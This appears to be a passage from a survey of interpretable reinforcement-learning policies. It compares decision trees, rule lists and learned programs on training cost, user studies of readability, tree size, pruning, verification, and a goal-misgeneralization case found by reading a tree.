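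Only distillation needs a finished teacher, and the teacher's quality limits what the tree can learn. Training the teacher also takes most of the environment steps. In Vos and Verwer's comparison, VIPER used about 10 million steps to train its DQN teacher and 4.7 million to extract the tree. DTPO has no teacher but used about 15 million steps, roughly the same total. Hu and colleagues trained DiPRL with 5 million steps on their robot tasks. Controllers written by a large model needed far fewer steps on most Atari games, but each revision requires a call to the model.

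Distillation is the most convenient way to compare policies of different sizes, because one teacher can train them all. DTPO and relaxed trees need a new training run for each size, and most relaxed trees also need a fixed shape. Vos and Verwer tried several size limits for both of their methods and kept the best of six runs. A nearly optimal return took 4 leaves for cart pole, 8 for the small frozen lake, 16 for the pendulum and at least 64 for swinging the pole up. Model-written programs have no comparable size limit unless the search penalises length.

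## How readable the trained policies are

Papers on tree, rule and program policies call a policy "interpretable" for at least four reasons: a person can work out its action in a given state by hand (called simulatability), it is small, a computer can prove facts about it, or a person can find its faults by reading it. A policy can have some of these properties without the others. VIPER's tree for the simulated running robot has 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to understand as a whole, but a person can still trace a single decision through it.

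### Predicting actions by hand

Silva and colleagues tested simulatability with an online questionnaire about cart pole. Each of the 15 participants received a simplified neural network and two converted policies, the hard tree that had scored 499.5 and the hard rule list that had scored 414.4. For each policy, participants predicted the action in five sample states and then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. The researchers also timed them.

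Participants rated both the tree and the rule list above the network. An analysis of variance gave F(2, 28) = 19.12 (p < 0.0001), and pairwise comparisons with the network gave t = 6.02 for the tree and t = 4.24 for the rule list. Participants also worked faster with both than with the network. Silva and colleagues compared the times with Friedman's test, which ranks the three policies separately for each participant. The statistic was 26, out of a maximum of 30 for 15 people and three policies, so the policies ranked in the same order for almost everyone. The time gap was largest between the rule list and the network.

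The network in this study was easier to use than a real one. Silva and colleagues reduced its weights to binary values and left out the activation functions, so it could compute only weighted sums. Participants who saw the full network afterwards said they would have given up on it. The study probably understates the advantage over a real network, by an unknown amount. It analysed ratings and times, but not whether the predictions were correct.

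Paleja and colleagues measured how accurately 34 people could calculate the outputs of driving policies in three forms: an ICCT drawn as a tree, a text description of an ICCT's rules, and a neural network. Each person used each form for three states. Each answer had two parts, acceleration and lane change, so the maximum score per form was six.

On the I-94 highway task, participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the text than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). Results were similar on the multi-lane ring road. The tree and the text did not differ significantly, so the rules themselves may help readers more than the diagram does.

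Two other predictions by Paleja and colleagues failed. They expected people to improve with practice, especially with the tree, but the first attempt was the fastest and most accurate. They suggest that participants grew tired, or that the first states were easier because fewer cars were on the road. They also expected a picture of the traffic to help, and it did not. The evidence on the picture is weak because different people saw different tasks and only some saw the picture, which left eight or nine people per combination if the groups were equal.

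Both studies support the claim that people can work out a small tree's action faster than a network's. The studies are not fully independent, since Andrew Silva and Matthew Gombolay worked on both. Neither varied tree size systematically, so they do not show how large a tree can grow before it loses this advantage. Neither tested oblique trees, logic rules or learned programs.

More recent studies use a similar task on Atari games. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants inferred a decision tree's actions in Ms. Pac-Man over four trials. The study used only this model, so it cannot show whether another kind of policy would have been easier.

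A person can also calculate an action without understanding what it will lead to. The lunar lander leaf from Paleja and colleagues described earlier sets both engines from the lander's angle. It applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0. At an angle of 0.1, its formulas give engine settings of 0.41 and 0.48, but a reader can't tell from these numbers whether the lander will touch down safely. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that continuous outputs like these may mean little to end users.

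### Small trees and their returns

Marton and colleagues counted the nodes (tests and leaves) in their trees for the five control tasks. SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, and soft trees converted after training averaged 16.5. Distilled trees averaged 60.3 with a depth limit of 5 and 291.6 with a depth limit of 8. Each table cell gives the number of nodes, then the return.

| Task | SYMPOL | Converted soft tree | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 |
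|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 39.4 / 500 | 14.2 / 128 | 61.8 / 446 | 315.0 / 476 |
| Acrobot | 78.6 / −80 | 17.0 / −205 | 56.5 / −97 | 173.0 / −75 |
| Lunar lander | 55.0 / −57 | 19.8 / −221 | 59.8 / −197 | 270.2 / −150 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 23.4 / 94 | 3.0 / −10 | 61.0 / 97 | 311.8 / 96 |
| Pendulum, continuous | 56.2 / −323 | 28.6 / −1343 | 62.2 / −1251 | 388.2 / −854 |

On every task, the converted soft trees are the smallest and have the lowest return. A smaller tree is an improvement only if it does the task about as well as the larger one. A tree with a single leaf that always pushes the cart left would be smaller than the converted trees, but it would score only about 10.

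By that standard, SYMPOL does best on cart pole and mountain car. Its cart pole trees are smaller than the distilled ones and earn higher returns, and its mountain car trees reach a similar return with less than half the nodes. On acrobot, the distilled trees of depth 5 are smaller than SYMPOL's but score somewhat lower. The tree sizes for lunar lander are of little use for comparison, because none of these methods learned to land.

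Most of these trees are probably larger than necessary. A tree of depth 5 has at most 63 nodes, so the smaller distilled trees are almost full, and merging neighboring leaves with the same action might shrink them. SYMPOL's trees also contain unnecessary tests. Marton and colleagues print a cart-pole tree with 59 nodes, in which 13 of the 29 tests check the cart's position, a feature they note the task does not require. They suggest that better pruning could make such trees easier to read.

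### Simple tests, weighted sums and linear leaves

A node count also does not reflect what each test contains. Hu and colleagues' cart-pole program uses one weighted sum of all four features and scores 500, as SYMPOL's trees do. The program has five numbers, while the 59-node tree has 29 thresholds. A tree with axis-aligned tests needs many of them to approximate one slanted boundary, because each test can only split the space parallel to an axis.

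Tracing one decision in a SYMPOL tree takes at most seven comparisons and no arithmetic, while evaluating the single condition takes four multiplications and several additions. The tree is probably easier to trace, since Silva and colleagues' participants were slower with weighted sums even after the weights had become binary.

The single condition can be easier to understand as a whole for a reader who knows some mechanics. Its two pole terms are 6.6θ + 2.3θ′, or 6.6(θ + 0.35θ′). The bracket is the angle the pole would reach in 0.35 seconds at its current speed, so the policy mainly pushes towards the side where the pole is about to lean. Few weighted sums have such a clear meaning. Weighted sums are also harder to edit than trees, because changing one weight moves the boundary everywhere, while changing a threshold in a tree affects only the states that reach that test.

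To read a tree with linear leaves, a person has to follow its branches to a leaf and then interpret the linear function there. The table shows Paleja and colleagues' ICCTs for the continuous lunar lander, where a return above 200 counts as success. The third column gives the total count of numbers that define each policy, including those that identify the chosen features.

| Leaf type | Leaves | Numbers in the policy | Return |
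|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 32 | 157 | 192 |
| One feature | 8 | 69 | 190 |
| Two features | 8 | 101 | 258 |
| Three features | 8 | 133 | 276 |
| All eight features | 8 | 165 | 301 |

The first and last policies contain almost equally many numbers but read very differently. With constant leaves, a reader makes five comparisons and finds the two engine settings in the leaf. When the leaves use all features, the reader makes three comparisons and then calculates two sums with eight weights each. Two features per leaf look like a good compromise, because each decision takes only three comparisons and four multiplications and the policy still lands successfully. Paleja and colleagues did not test this preference on users, and they call the relationship between depth, the number of features per leaf and interpretability unclear.

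### Measures that need no participants

User studies are expensive and can cover only a few policies. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) therefore use the time a computer takes to calculate an action and the size of the policy's program as proxies for simulatability. They criticise using node counts to compare different kinds of policy, since a tree node and a network unit involve different amounts of work.

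Before measuring, they "unfold" each policy by writing out all its operations. Without this step, a network could look short and run fast because a single library call performs thousands of multiplications.

Across about 40,000 policies, the ranking of the kinds of policy depended on which proxy for interpretability Kohler and colleagues used. No kind offered the best balance between return and interpretability on every task. The two proxies can disagree. For example, a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves is fast because it needs only ten comparisons per decision, but its program contains 1,023 tests. A weighted sum of 20 features takes 20 multiplications but fits on one line.

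Both proxies measure a computer's work, which may differ from a person's effort. People find it much easier to compare two numbers than to multiply them, and neither proxy measures whether a feature means anything to the reader.

Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as their proxy and study how far they can prune a distilled tree before it stops working. They start with up to 1,024 leaves and compare three methods:

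- **Depth.** Cut the tree at a maximum depth and put the most common action at each cut.
- **Impurity.** Turn a node into a leaf if nearly all its examples have the same action.
- **Use and return.** Run the policy, remove the nodes it visits least, and keep the change only if the return stays high enough.

After each step, they merge neighboring leaves with the same action.

The third method limits how much return can be lost in each pruning step and in total. Suppose the original return is 200, each step may lose up to 10, and the lowest acceptable return is 160. If the last tree scored 195, the next must score at least 185. The required score never rises above 190, so one lucky evaluation cannot block all further pruning.

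This method did best on most tasks. On cart pole, it reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the return. For the continuous lunar lander, Ringer and Tokic report these steps:

| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves gets a higher return than the one with 126, so a larger tree is not always better. Part of this difference may be chance, because the returns vary widely, and choosing the best step after seeing the returns tends to overstate its return. On most tasks, pruning past a certain point sharply reduced the return.

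Harder tasks may need trees too large to read. Before pruning, the distilled tree for half-cheetah had up to 1,024 leaves but scored only 5,023, compared with its teacher's 8,898. On a two-legged walking task, the distilled tree scored 1,815 and its teacher 3,917.

Ringer and Tokic write that researchers still need user studies to find out which measures match human understanding. They point out that a larger tree with clear attributes may be more readable than a smaller one. Their distillation method comes from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, which allows oblique tests. A leaf count does not distinguish oblique tests from tests on one feature.

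### What linear-time verification covers

Paleja and colleagues argue that a computer can verify an ICCT in time proportional to the tree's size. Verification here means finding the outputs a policy can produce for a given range of inputs. For example, an engineer may want a guarantee that a car never accelerates at more than 5 m/s² when a person is within 5 metres.

At the root of the tree, every feature can have any value. Each axis-aligned test splits the range of one feature in two, so each leaf covers a box with a lower and an upper limit for every feature. One pass through a tree with n tests and d features finds all the boxes in O(nd) time. A computer can then check the output for every box that overlaps the inputs in question.

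The boxes also show how much a state can change before the output leaves an allowed range. Suppose outputs up to 2 are acceptable, and a tree outputs 3 if x > 0.6 and y > 0.5, and at most 1 otherwise. From the state (0.3, 0.4), x must rise by 0.3 and y by 0.1 to reach the forbidden box. If an error can affect all features at once, the policy is safe as long as no feature is off by more than 0.3. In general, the safe limit is found by taking the largest required change for each forbidden box, then the smallest of these values. Paleja and colleagues' formula mistakenly takes the smallest change within each box too. This would give 0.1 here, although a change of 0.1 leaves x too low to enter the box. Correcting the formula does not affect the running time.

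If the leaves hold linear formulas, the output in a box is highest when each feature is at the limit that raises it, and lowest when each is at the opposite limit. Finding both takes d steps per leaf, so the total time is still of order nd. The features need known limits because a linear formula has no highest value over an unlimited range.

The result does not extend to oblique trees such as those of DTSemNet, because their leaves cover regions with slanted sides. A computer can still analyse these regions, for example by solving a linear program for each leaf, but this takes longer. Even for axis-aligned trees, the analysis time grows linearly with the number of nodes, which can double with each extra level.

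The guarantee also covers only single decisions. A limit on acceleration does not prove that the car will never hit anyone, because that depends on how the car and the person move over the following seconds. Such a proof requires a model of the environment. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama used one to show that their modified tree never loses at simplified Pong.

For neural networks, the same kind of question is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Small networks can still be quick to verify. Paleja and colleagues compare trees and networks theoretically, and Kohler and colleagues measured verification times only for networks, so neither shows how much verification time a tree saves at the sizes people use.

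### Finding a fault by reading the tree

Marton and colleagues give an example of a policy whose text revealed a fault. In the DistShift grid, an agent must avoid lava and reach a goal. The goal is always in the top right corner during training, and the lava never moves. SYMPOL solved this task, so the fault did not show in its score.

The tree tests which objects are in the squares around the agent. Marton and colleagues read it and saw that the agent had learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava, but had no rule for finding the goal or for getting around lava in its way. This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns useful skills but pursues a different goal from the intended one. The two goals lead to the same behavior in training, so they receive the same reward.

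Marton and colleagues then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as expected from reading the tree. Other policies, including ones that people cannot read, failed in the same way. When they retrained SYMPOL on varied layouts, it learned a new tree that recognises the goal and avoids lava and walls. They report that this policy solves the randomised grids.

The case shows that reading a policy can reveal a fault and its cause before anyone tests for the fault. It does not show how often this works. Experts found the fault in a policy they had trained themselves, on a task designed to test for misgeneralisation. Moving the goal would also have exposed the failure in a neural network, but not the reason for it.

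Marton and colleagues argue that distilled trees are less suitable for such checks because they can behave differently from the network they imitate. This difference matters if the network is the policy in use. If the distilled tree is used instead, reading it is just as informative as reading a SYMPOL tree. On DistShift, distilled trees scored slightly higher than SYMPOL.

### Readable features and misplaced trust

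The DistShift tree is readable partly because its inputs are already labeled "wall", "lava" and "goal". Most of the work on readable policies starts from features like these. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* says it tests "meaningful state features". For StarCraft II, Silva and colleagues replaced the screen image with 37 numbers about the units, and the keyboard and mouse with ten actions.

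If the inputs were pixels, a tree could test whether pixel 3,041 is brighter than 0.5. A person could follow this test by hand and a computer could verify it, but it would explain nothing about the agent's behavior. Silva and colleagues suggest learning features automatically in future work, but someone would then have to interpret those features before the tree made sense.

Hu and colleagues warn that readable syntax may lead users to rely on a program even if nobody has validated its behavior. A short program can still fail in situations outside its training. Hu and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether DiPRL's programs help people.

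Some user studies now ask participants how much they trust a policy. *ReShap* has participants rate their trust in the tree on a five-point scale after they have inferred its actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) shows people clips of the original policy and of its readable substitute, and asks how much they trust each agent's decisions. A high rating is not necessarily a good result, because a participant could give one just because the rules look sensible or the clip went well. To detect misplaced trust, a study would need to include faulty policies and check whether people trust them less.
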